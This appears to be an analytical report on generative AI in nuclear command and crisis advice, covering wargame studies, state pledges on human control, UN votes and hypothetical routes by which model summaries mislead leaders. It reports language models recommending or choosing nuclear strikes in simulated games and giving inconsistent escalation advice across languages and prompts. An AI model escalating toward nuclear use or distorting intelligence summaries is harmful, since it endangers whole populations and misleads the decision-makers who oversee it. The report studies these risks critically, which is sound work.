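Ninety-five per cent is a maximum for the share of games with a nuclear strike, because the count could include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne gave each action a number, hidden from the models, and counted everything from 450 (a limited nuclear strike) upwards as nuclear use. That includes the actions at 850 and 950, which are threats to destroy cities and preparations to do so.

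Computer Weekly also gives GPT-5.2 a rate of 79 per cent for tactical strikes, but the paper gives that figure for Gemini and 64 per cent for GPT-5.2. All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the tournament. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 to all-out war the other two times.

### Asking for advice

Research of this kind goes back to Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that GPT-4-Base was the worst. It was the only one that hadn't gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards the answers people prefer. All five models are now obsolete, and an army would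 have little reason to deploy a model without that training.

Newer models rarely recommend nuclear use when they answer a single question instead of playing to win. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked every version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

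The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. DeepSeek's model did this for 42 per cent of prompts, which matters because PLA buyers often ask for DeepSeek. An officer who asks only once has no way of knowing that the next answer might be different.

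Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows a good deal of random variation. A lower setting would probably make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

The models' advice also varied widely by country. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines, and the models sometimes cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, which was largest for DeepSeek, at 8.3 percentage points.

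All these prompts were in English, and language can matter a great deal. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move in a board game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent couldn't retaliate. In the version where the player was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese or French ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of runs in English, 13 per cent in Japanese and 100 per cent in French. Mistral's model launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every language and every version of the game.

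Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. When Touchent told Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English, the model's launch rate in the same game rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the English prompt told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Launching was the winning move by design, so a high rate partly reflects the model following its instruction to win. Each version had only 30 runs. But differences this large mean a French officer can't rely on a safety test that someone else ran in English.

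Presenting coercion as an opportunity can also make models more aggressive. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about control of Greenland in which all eight models escalated more under this framing. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the increase for Claude Opus 4.7 was only 0.015 on the study's scale.

Models have given more measured answers about a real war. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) covers their answers at 11 points during the war with Iran, and they didn't generally predict an apocalypse. Gemini 3.1 Flash, for example, rated a world war unlikely but predicted that the regional war would have global effects. However, commenting on a war is a different task from advising one side how to win it.

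Leo Keay, who simulates possible wars between the United States and China, argues in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that the King's College games offer limited insight into real escalation. Keay gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then had it weigh escalation against restraint over hundreds of runs. Nuclear use tended to occur when one side was about to lose a campaign, and it usually stayed limited. Keay found the same pattern in exercises with people, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the simulations already drew on lessons from such exercises.

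Keay also thinks that refusing to use AI for analysis would be risky, because nuclear strategists have so few real crises to study. That is a good reason to run thousands of simulations in peacetime, which doesn't require connecting a model to a command system.

### Officers who check the answer

Supporters of fast adoption reasonably reply to these experiments that no model will be in command and that an officer can reject its advice. How well this safeguard works depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies.

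Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

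The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages seem to include trials with correct advice. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated rates of about 8 and 18 per cent. Military training may explain the difference, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

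The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Testing is a sensible basis for trust, but only if it has taken place. An army that cuts back on tests to field a model sooner deprives its officers of information they need to judge it.

An army could buy an accurate model and get little benefit from it if its personnel distrust the model and often reject correct advice. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, but these figures are probably too high. The paper describes the analysis as covering cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, yet it counts 516 trials for the cadets. That is close to the expected total of all easier trials with AI advice, which is about 524 (236 cadets with five easier trials each, and AI advice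 in four of the nine conditions). Many of the "rejections" may therefore have come from cadets who kept their first answer because it was already right.

Still, ignoring a machine's output can be as deadly as following it. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result.

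The aircraft test shows only roughly how officers would treat a language model. A cadet who doubted the advice could compare the wings and tail with the guide, but an officer who doubts a model's summary of a hundred reports has to go back to the reports, which uses up the time the model saved. More accurate models don't entirely solve this problem. Earlier research found that people made more of these mistakes with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied, probably because they stopped checking. As models improve, they will make fewer errors, but officers may catch a smaller share of them.

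### What simulations leave out

None of these experiments includes a working military staff. In Payne's games, a single model made every decision for a country. In a real headquarters, intelligence officers, lawyers and commanders argue about what to do, and the model may only have summarised the reports they read. Using a model this way could be safer, because staff can object to a bad recommendation, or more dangerous, because they can't consider a fact that the summary left out. A game in which the model openly chooses a nuclear strike can't show which effect is stronger.

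Researchers also have to work around refusals. Touchent presented the launch decision as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A refusal might be the safest response in a real crisis, but a military version might refuse less often, since the Pentagon has asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". It would also have its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing every such system separately.

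Most of the studies did not compare models with people. Nobody asked human experts the benchmark's questions five times, so it is unclear whether they would have been more consistent than the models. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare the two, in a US–China wargame without nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That is a reason for concern, but those models are now more than two years old.

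Weighing the risk of unreliable models against the risk of delay, as Hegseth does, requires knowing how often staffs miss a model's bad advice and what happens when they do. The simulations can't measure how often this happens. Exercises with real officers could, if the Pentagon compared decisions made with and without the model and had judges score them without knowing which were which. Until it has such results, any claim about which risk is greater is a guess.

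### Checking on an adversary

A government that kept language models out of crisis advice only as long as its rivals did the same would need a way to check that they had. Arms inspectors have solved hard verification problems involving physical objects. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

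Fujimoto and Benz use this example to show that AI arms control has no equivalent of a neutron detector for language models. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, but their methods aren't yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors would also have to find the model first, and a state could delete it before they arrived and reinstall it after they left.

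Some strategists have proposed deterrence instead. Under a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would threaten to sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. But they would still have to detect the bid, and sabotage based on a wrong guess could start a conflict.

Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures, which Cold War governments also used. Under these measures, states share information and cooperate without agreeing to limits. Governments often share only what makes them look good, but a state in the second payoff table needs only to think that its rival is more likely than not to show restraint. Evidence of restraint is most useful when a government gives something up to provide it. If a government published a rule requiring months of testing before a model could advise commanders, and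 then visibly delayed its own projects to comply, its rivals would learn more than they would from a promise.

A state can also make restraint less risky by testing models, training officers and organising its data, while keeping the software out of live crisis work unless a rival moves first. Suppose this raises the score for restraining alone from 1 to 1.5, because the state could catch up faster. Restraint then scores 1.5 + 2.5p and adopting still scores 2 + p, so restraint is better whenever p is above one third. But preparation looks a lot like adoption from the outside, and a rival that can't tell the difference may decide to adopt.

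## What the five have said about human control of nuclear weapons

All five governments have made some kind of human control statement, a public assurance that people, not machines, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. In 2021 a US commission on AI suggested the simple wording "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The five chose their own words, and they have promised rather different things.

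Most of the wording below comes from *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control. The last column is a judgement about whether each promise also covers the information and advice a leader receives before deciding.

| Date | Government | Where | Promise | Covers advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
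| June 2022 | Britain | Defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times | Unclear |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Joint paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| October 2022 | United States | Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for all such actions when the president decides to start or end nuclear use | Yes |
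| November 2024 | United States, China | Meeting of Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| 2024 | United States | Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | No |
| November 2025 | China | White paper on arms control | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Probably not |
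| 2026 | France | National report to the treaty conference | Refers back to the promise of August 2022 | Yes |
| May 2026 | Russia | National report to the treaty conference | "human involvement and judgment" have a "decisive role" | Unclear |
| May 2026 | United States | National report to the treaty conference | A human "in the loop", "in all cases", for informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |

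### Before, during and after the decision

The United States, Britain and France all use the phrase "informing and executing", which covers both the staff work that precedes a decision and the steps that carry it out. The phrase Biden and Xi agreed on covers only the decision itself. The part of section 1638 about human action covers only what happens after the decision, so an AI system could recommend a strike without breaching that part.

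A weakness of the broader phrase is that governments have no agreed definition of a "critical" action. Each can decide for itself whether sorting intelligence reports a week before a crisis, for example, counts as one. The Trump administration left the word out in May 2026. Its promise could be broader than the 2022 review's, because it isn't limited to critical actions. It could also be narrower, because one person somewhere in the process might be enough, whereas the 2022 review promised a person for every critical action.

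"In the loop" has a fairly clear meaning for weapons. In 2012 the US Defense Department applied it to systems that require "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets", according to the Arms Control Association. If a person is "on the loop", the system can act by itself, but the person can stop it. A fully automated system has nobody in either position.

These definitions suit a missile launcher much better than a language model that summarises reports. The model doesn't engage a target, so it isn't obvious what the person has to select or authorise. Perhaps an officer only has to read the summary before sending it on.

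Britain's June 2022 promise to keep its nuclear weapons under human control applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It leaves Britain free to put AI into those systems.

The United States promises "human control" of nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of conventional force. Saalman thinks this difference could complicate the rules for platforms with both roles. A B-52 bomber, for example, can carry nuclear or conventional missiles, so the same mission-planning software might come under either standard.

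### Chinese and Russian wording

China was most specific in its 2024 statement with the United States. Its white paper a year later referred instead to "relevant weapons systems", a phrase close to one China had used at the UN in 2021. Nuclear weapons are surely relevant if any weapons are, so the white paper's promise could cover more than the 2024 one. But Beijing decides which systems are relevant, and a language model that writes briefings isn't a weapons system in the ordinary sense. China also said human control is meant to prevent "unauthorized actions", which describes a missile launching without an order better than a leader giving an order based on bad information.

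Saalman sees the return to general wording as a sign that China's position could change. That is possible, but the wording may be general because the passage deals with military AI as a whole. China isn't known to have withdrawn the 2024 statement.

Russia told the treaty conference that human judgement plays a decisive role "in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's top leaders. A decisive human role still leaves room for software to contribute. Commenting on a UN resolution about military AI, Russia called human control an important constraint. But it opposed putting the terms "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" or "explainability" into international agreements because, it said, international law doesn't clearly define them.

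*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that states spent much of 2025 debating the term "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in talks on autonomous weapons. Most states favoured the term. Austria and Pakistan thought the laws of war already required such control, while the United States considered it useful guidance but not a legal requirement.

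Negotiators usually settle the meaning of vague terms by negotiating, though, and Russia has resisted that too. At UN talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, its representative firmly opposed any binding measures, as Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reported. (The English versions of Russia's statements are unofficial machine translations, so it would be unwise to read much into a single word.)

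### A briefing that breaks no promise

Suppose satellites show a rival's mobile missile launchers leaving their bases at night. Within an hour a government's crisis staff have 400 reports, and an LLM condenses them into two pages. One report mentions that the rival holds an exercise at this time every year, but the summary leaves this out. A duty officer reads the summary, sees nothing wrong and sends it to the leader. The leader has 15 minutes, believes an attack is coming and orders a strike. Officers verify the order and launch the missiles.

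If an AI model informed a leader's decision to launch nuclear weapons, a government that had made every promise in the table could still argue that it had kept them all. The leader would have made the decision, as Biden and Xi promised, and officers would have carried it out through positive actions, as section 1638 requires. Humans would have controlled the missiles until launch, which satisfies China's wording, and human judgement would have been decisive, which satisfies Russia's. The broader American promise would arguably hold too, because an officer would have been in the loop when the model informed the leader.

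The joint paper of 2022 gives critics the best grounds for complaint. It promises human control over how decisions are informed as well as how they are made, and an officer who can't tell what an AI summary omits has little control over how a decision is informed. But the three governments have never defined control in a way that would settle the argument.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes a stricter minimum. Leaders should know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The leader in the example had the authority, but 15 minutes is very little time to question a summary of 400 reports, and nobody had to tell the leader that a model wrote it. None of the promises in the table includes these conditions.

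Governments can fairly reply that human staff leave things out too, and that no leader can read 400 reports in a crisis. A ban on software in everything that informs a nuclear decision would also rule out programs that have processed radar data for decades. These are good reasons not to promise too much, but they don't explain why governments can't promise to label text that a model wrote, which would burden them very little.

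### Votes at the United Nations

In December 2025 the five had a chance to support a stricter text, UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, member states demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications as a whole, not only of the decision to launch. They urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to that effect and to explain, as far as security allows, how they carry them out. The preamble lists hallucinations among the dangers, so it addresses generative AI more directly than any of the promises in the table.

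The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). France, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, and China abstained. The three Western states opposed the text even though its preamble quoted the French and British promise and the one by Biden and Xi.

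RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises their reasons. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text didn't reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the Assembly shouldn't discuss the matter until the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves.

The first objection is accurate, since the only benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification. But it is a weak reason to oppose a demand that these governments say they already meet. They may also have objected to the resolution's opening, which calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, or wanted to avoid the questions that a published policy would invite about how it works. The vote is therefore good evidence that they don't want other states to set the terms,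 but it does little to show that any of them wants machines to control nuclear weapons.

Russia's objection is less persuasive because the discussion it wanted has not begun. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice.

The five split differently on a broader resolution about military AI, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5. Britain and France co-sponsored it, Russia and the United States opposed it, and China neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. It now feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution set up the Geneva talks of June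 2026, which the United States did not attend.

Resolution 80/23 isn't legally binding, but it put AI in nuclear command on the agenda for the General Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026. The nuclear-armed states therefore can't keep the subject out of the UN altogether.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that the nine states known or believed to have such weapons, including the five, had boycotted the conference.

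### Summit texts and the treaty conference

Governments have also discussed military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, states produced a "Blueprint for Action" that repeats the "informing and executing" wording of 2022. Sixty-three countries endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, but China did not. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, thinks that American, Russian and Chinese support for the process is lacking and that the summits cover too many subjects to deal properly with nuclear weapons.

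In 2023 the United States launched its own declaration on responsible military AI and asked other countries to join it. The first draft included the same sentence on human control of nuclear weapons as the joint paper of 2022, but the published version left it out. The United States endorsed the promise again in Seoul in 2024.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members held their five-yearly review conference in New York in spring 2026. It ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome, as the previous two had. The main product on AI was therefore the national reports, in which each government described its own policy. Kimball reports that the five nuclear-weapon states forced the removal of passages that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The last draft only called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue".

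The P5 also discuss nuclear doctrine and risk in a forum of their own. The European Leadership Network urged them in July to develop a common agenda there on human control, communication after incidents and the treatment of AI-generated assessments in warning systems. They may have taken this up in their consultations in autumn 2026, but no agreed text is publicly known.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

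China and the United States have gone further with each other than the five have as a group. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In China's account, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and wanted the technology "always under human control" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

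The incident channel could be more useful than another promise. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's military network, officials would have an established way to explain what had happened. But neither side has given many details, and the channel would work only if officials answered it in a crisis.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. In the first, people should be involved in "any military decisions" that "SI" makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name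 for AI. The White House said in September that Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The first version would cover the choice of a single target, whereas the second would cover only the start of a major operation. Neither mentions nuclear weapons, although a nuclear strike would certainly count as a major operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since a person who switches on an autonomous system is involved in what it does, even if they don't control it.

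Reports of this agreement rest on Bessent's television interview rather than a joint text, so they are much weaker evidence than the Biden–Xi statement, which both governments included in their published accounts. Bessent had just returned from the meeting and had no obvious reason to invent an agreement, but he did present it as one of the trip's main achievements. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Formal rules also look unlikely for now. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the same trip, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

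### How much the promises are worth

Section 1638 is the only promise in the table that a legislature has put into law. In it, Congress only declared a policy about what AI "should not" do, whereas the 2023 bill on autonomous nuclear launches would have denied funding for them. The other promises are policy papers, national reports and a statement after a meeting, and a government can change its policy on its own. Kimball considers such policies inadequate for that reason, and calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but clearly insufficient.

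The promises also require little of the governments that make them. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, though they have not formally committed to renouncing one. Few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine anyway. A government could sign the Biden–Xi statement whether it planned to keep LLMs out of crisis advice or to rely on them, so a rival learns very little about its plans from the statement.

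The American promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons has lasted longer than one might have expected. Trump replaced Biden's policy on AI in national security and told the armed forces to move faster, yet his administration repeated the promise in May 2026, in some respects more firmly. Saalman had warned in February that American policy might be changing. A promise that is easy to keep can last because nobody gains much by breaking it, and this one concerns an outcome that every government has reason to fear.

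Such promises can also spread to other states. India said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control, and Pakistan has urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse the principle. The promises also give negotiators a starting point. The European Leadership Network calls the Biden–Xi statement an encouraging precedent, even though the two leaders left open how it should work. Perry World House thinks agreement may be easier to reach on AI in nuclear systems than on many other nuclear questions. It also argues that agreements can keep up with AI, despite the common objection that AI changes too fast, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. The Pentagon's 30-day rule weakens that argument for language models, but changes to nuclear command are likely to take much longer.

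The statements are fairly good evidence that none of the five wants a machine to order a nuclear strike, but they do very little to limit what a machine may write for the person who gives the order. Kimball proposes rules that would limit this. Governments would keep AI for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, stop using AI-assisted software to select nuclear targets, and report regularly to an international group of experts on the tools they use. Each of these steps would require a government to give up some freedom or some secrecy.

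## How generative AI could reach nuclear decisions

A language model could affect a nuclear decision without being part of any nuclear system. For example, an analyst at a conventional headquarters might use one to summarise intercepted messages, and the summary might reach the officers who advise the president.

With direct integration, engineers build a model into NC3, so that warnings, assessments or orders pass through it. With indirect influence, a model elsewhere changes what nuclear commanders know or expect, often through entanglement. Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, networks or staff between conventional and nuclear missions, so that a change to one affects the other. In a June 2025 paper, SIPRI cites American early-warning satellites, which look for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers, whose missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

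The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more conventional systems feed into them or could. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, therefore considers indirect influence from AI "all but certain". Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who used to run Project Maven.

Some of the overlap is deliberate. Richard Correll, who now heads US Strategic Command, told senators in 2025 that US forces should provide "strategic ambiguity regarding conventional or nuclear capabilities", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. Ambiguity may make an adversary more cautious but may also lead it to assume the worst.

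### Warning and attack assessment

A generative model would be most useful after sensors have detected a launch, when officers have to explain the data. It could compare the tracks with past launches and announced tests, then write that the launch is probably a test.

The most dangerous error here would be a wrong explanation of a correct detection. For instance, the model might attribute a real launch to a test announced for the following week. Watch officers could catch this by checking the announcement and the raw data, as their predecessors checked the data in 1979, but they might have only a few minutes to do so.

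No public evidence shows any of the five states using a generative model for early warning. The closest American project is a plan by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the plan but doesn't say what kind of model it would use. Agahi also describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It judges objects by their speed, shape and altitude, so it is a detector, not a generative model. Saalman reports that China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has worked on AI that predicts the path of hypersonic glide vehicles, which doesn't require a language model either.

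### Intelligence summaries

Generative AI is most likely to reach nuclear decisions through summaries, because language models already summarise material in ordinary intelligence work. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. That statement doesn't show that any of Claude's summaries reached nuclear commanders, but Shanahan warns that the output of generative AI can enter the broader assessments behind nuclear planning, sometimes without a label.

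A model summarising messages might drop the word "unconfirmed", confuse two units with similar names or present a possibility as a fact. The analyst who has the original messages can catch such errors, but officers further along usually see only the summary. An adversary could also cause errors on purpose, and Shanahan suggests that it might use language models to write disinformation that distorts the signs a warning staff looks for.

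SIPRI distinguishes between puzzles, which more data can solve, and mysteries, such as what a foreign leader intends. AI is much better at puzzles. A summary can mix the two in one sentence. For example, a report that trucks have left a depot "in preparation for an attack" states a guess about their purpose as if it had been observed along with their departure.

The Chinese evidence predates ChatGPT. A unit of the PLA's Strategic Support Force had ordered a multilingual text-processing system by 2021, so the order provides little evidence about current language models.

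### Planning and the choice of options

Military staffs can prepare nuclear plans in peacetime, when a model might draft sections or check them against the leader's guidance. Officers would have weeks or months to find its mistakes. In a crisis, the same model might adapt a plan in minutes and write the page of options that the leader reads.

Such a page could mislead without containing a false statement. It might list five responses but leave out the option of waiting an hour for better satellite images. An experienced planner would probably notice the omission, but a leader facing a first nuclear crisis might not. SIPRI adds that wording and layout can push a leader towards escalation even when the software recommends nothing. For example, the software could describe the same photograph as showing that the rival "has moved 12 launchers" or "has surged 12 launchers".

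There is no public proof that any of the five powers uses a generative model to write nuclear options. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced pilots of generative AI for 15 kinds of work, including command and control and decision support, but Saalman mentions no nuclear use in describing them. Saalman also sees signs that AI helps with mission planning for the B-52H bomber, but the kind of AI is unclear.

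### Cyber defence of nuclear networks

A language model can read computer code and network logs, explain suspicious activity and write a fix. If it runs as an agent, it may also apply the fix. It could miss an intruder, as people do, or mistake harmless traffic for an attack and cut off a working link. If that link carried warning data or messages to submarines, losing it during a crisis might lead commanders to think that an attack had begun.

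Engineers can prevent much of this by testing repairs on a copy of the network and requiring a person to approve any change to the live one. Backup links that the agent doesn't control would also help.

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) gives recent evidence of AI, broadly defined, being integrated directly into American NC3, citing cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon is still making progress. It doesn't specify whether the tools are generative. Some may be, since language models are good at finding flaws in code, but security software used machine learning to spot unusual traffic long before ChatGPT. An AI platform for detecting cyber threats, which China contracted for in November 2020, was probably of this older kind, and reports of the contract don't link it to nuclear networks.

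### Maintenance and the stockpile

The clearest documented use of language models in nuclear weapons work is at the US national laboratories. According to Saalman, OpenAI announced a deal in January 2025 to supply its models to as many as 15,000 researchers there. OpenAI and Microsoft would also put a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The work was to include nuclear security, with help from OpenAI researchers who have security clearances.

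The 15,000 scientists work in scientific research generally, and many of them probably have nothing to do with weapons. OpenAI described the nuclear work as reducing the risk of war and securing weapons and materials. The National Nuclear Security Administration's order to pause work with Claude suggests that some of its teams were also using Anthropic's model.

A scientist might ask a model to summarise old test reports or write code for a simulation. A wrong unit in the code could make an ageing component seem safer than it is. Colleagues can take weeks to check the code by running it on a problem with a known answer and comparing the result with experiments. An undetected error could still give a leader false confidence in the weapons, but it is very unlikely to set off a crisis by itself.

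The laboratories also use generative models that don't produce text. Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley are developing one that produces virtual views of the beam inside a particle accelerator. The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, has published research on generative AI. This shows interest and perhaps trials, but it doesn't show that the academy uses generative AI to design warheads. A Chinese nuclear power company has connected its AI platform to DeepSeek, but that is civilian work.

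Much of the AI in maintenance is simpler. Drones photograph the surface of B-52s so crews can look for damage, and Mishra and Reiner describe software that learns from past failures to predict when equipment is likely to break down. A language model could help a technician search the manual, and the technician could check its answer against the text.

### Conventional systems

AI used in conventional operations can also cause events that nuclear commanders then have to interpret. For example, a planning model might recommend bombing a radar that guides an enemy's air defences, with nothing in its documents to show that the radar also watches for ballistic missiles. If the bombing succeeds, the enemy loses part of its nuclear warning system without knowing why.

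Something similar has already happened without a generative model. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and a strategic early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such an attack doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war. But in 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to put more emphasis on air attacks, including by drones.

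China may have a similar problem. A study that Saalman cites suggests that early-warning data goes to the joint theatre command posts, which also direct conventional forces. Nuclear orders, though, would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the launch units. An enemy that struck a theatre post to win a conventional battle could therefore also damage China's early warning of a nuclear attack.

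Targeting officers could catch a bad recommendation if they had a list of sites with nuclear roles and a nuclear specialist to consult. But states keep many such sites secret, so the list could be incomplete.

The United States had language models in Maven during the war with Iran, which is the best evidence of generative AI in a conventional targeting system. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war did not test whether this safeguard works.

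### One wrong sentence

In a hypothetical example, a rival's supply officer asks a colleague by radio whether a warhead convoy could leave by Thursday. A model translates and summarises the intercept as "A warhead convoy will leave by Thursday." The analyst on duty has 300 intercepts and checks 20 of the summaries against the originals, but not this one.

A regional headquarters feeds the summary into its own model along with a dozen others. The new version says the rival is moving warheads this week, but omits that this comes from a single intercept. A second intelligence agency copies the line into its own report, so the warning staff at the nuclear command believe that two agencies have found the same thing. Satellite images show trucks at the depot, as they do most weeks, but the staff take them for the convoy.

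A rough calculation shows how much harm the copying can do. Suppose the staff put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent (odds of 1 to 19) and think a report of moving warheads is four times as likely if the rival is preparing to attack as if it is not. One such report raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent. If they treat the copy as independent evidence, they multiply by four again and get 16 to 19, or about 46 per cent. The real intercept, a question about transport, should hardly have changed their estimate.

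Planners then ask a model for ways to respond to a rival that is dispersing its warheads. Its answers may all be sensible for that situation. When the leader confers with the defence minister and the senior commanders, one of them says that two agencies have reported warheads on the move and that satellite images support the reports. Everyone in the conference is speaking honestly, but none of them has seen the intercept.

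The leader decides against a strike but orders nuclear bombers to disperse to other airfields. The rival sees the bombers leave and moves its warheads out of the depot. The earlier sentence about the warheads was false when it was written, but the next day's intelligence will seem to confirm it.

Any of these people could have stopped the error by checking the intercept, but each had less reason to do so than the one before. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would help, but it wouldn't show which sentence is wrong, and officers may ignore a label that appears on every page. A link from each claim to its original source would be more useful, because it would also expose the copied report.

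A tired human translator could make the same mistake, but a model could make it in thousands of documents. Two agencies working separately could also both misread the same intercept if they use the same model.

The danger also depends on the country. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes on warning of an attack, whereas France has no launch-on-warning policy. In France, Russia and the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective decision. A collective decision gives more people a chance to question a claim in an AI-generated summary, but only if they don't all rely on the same summary.

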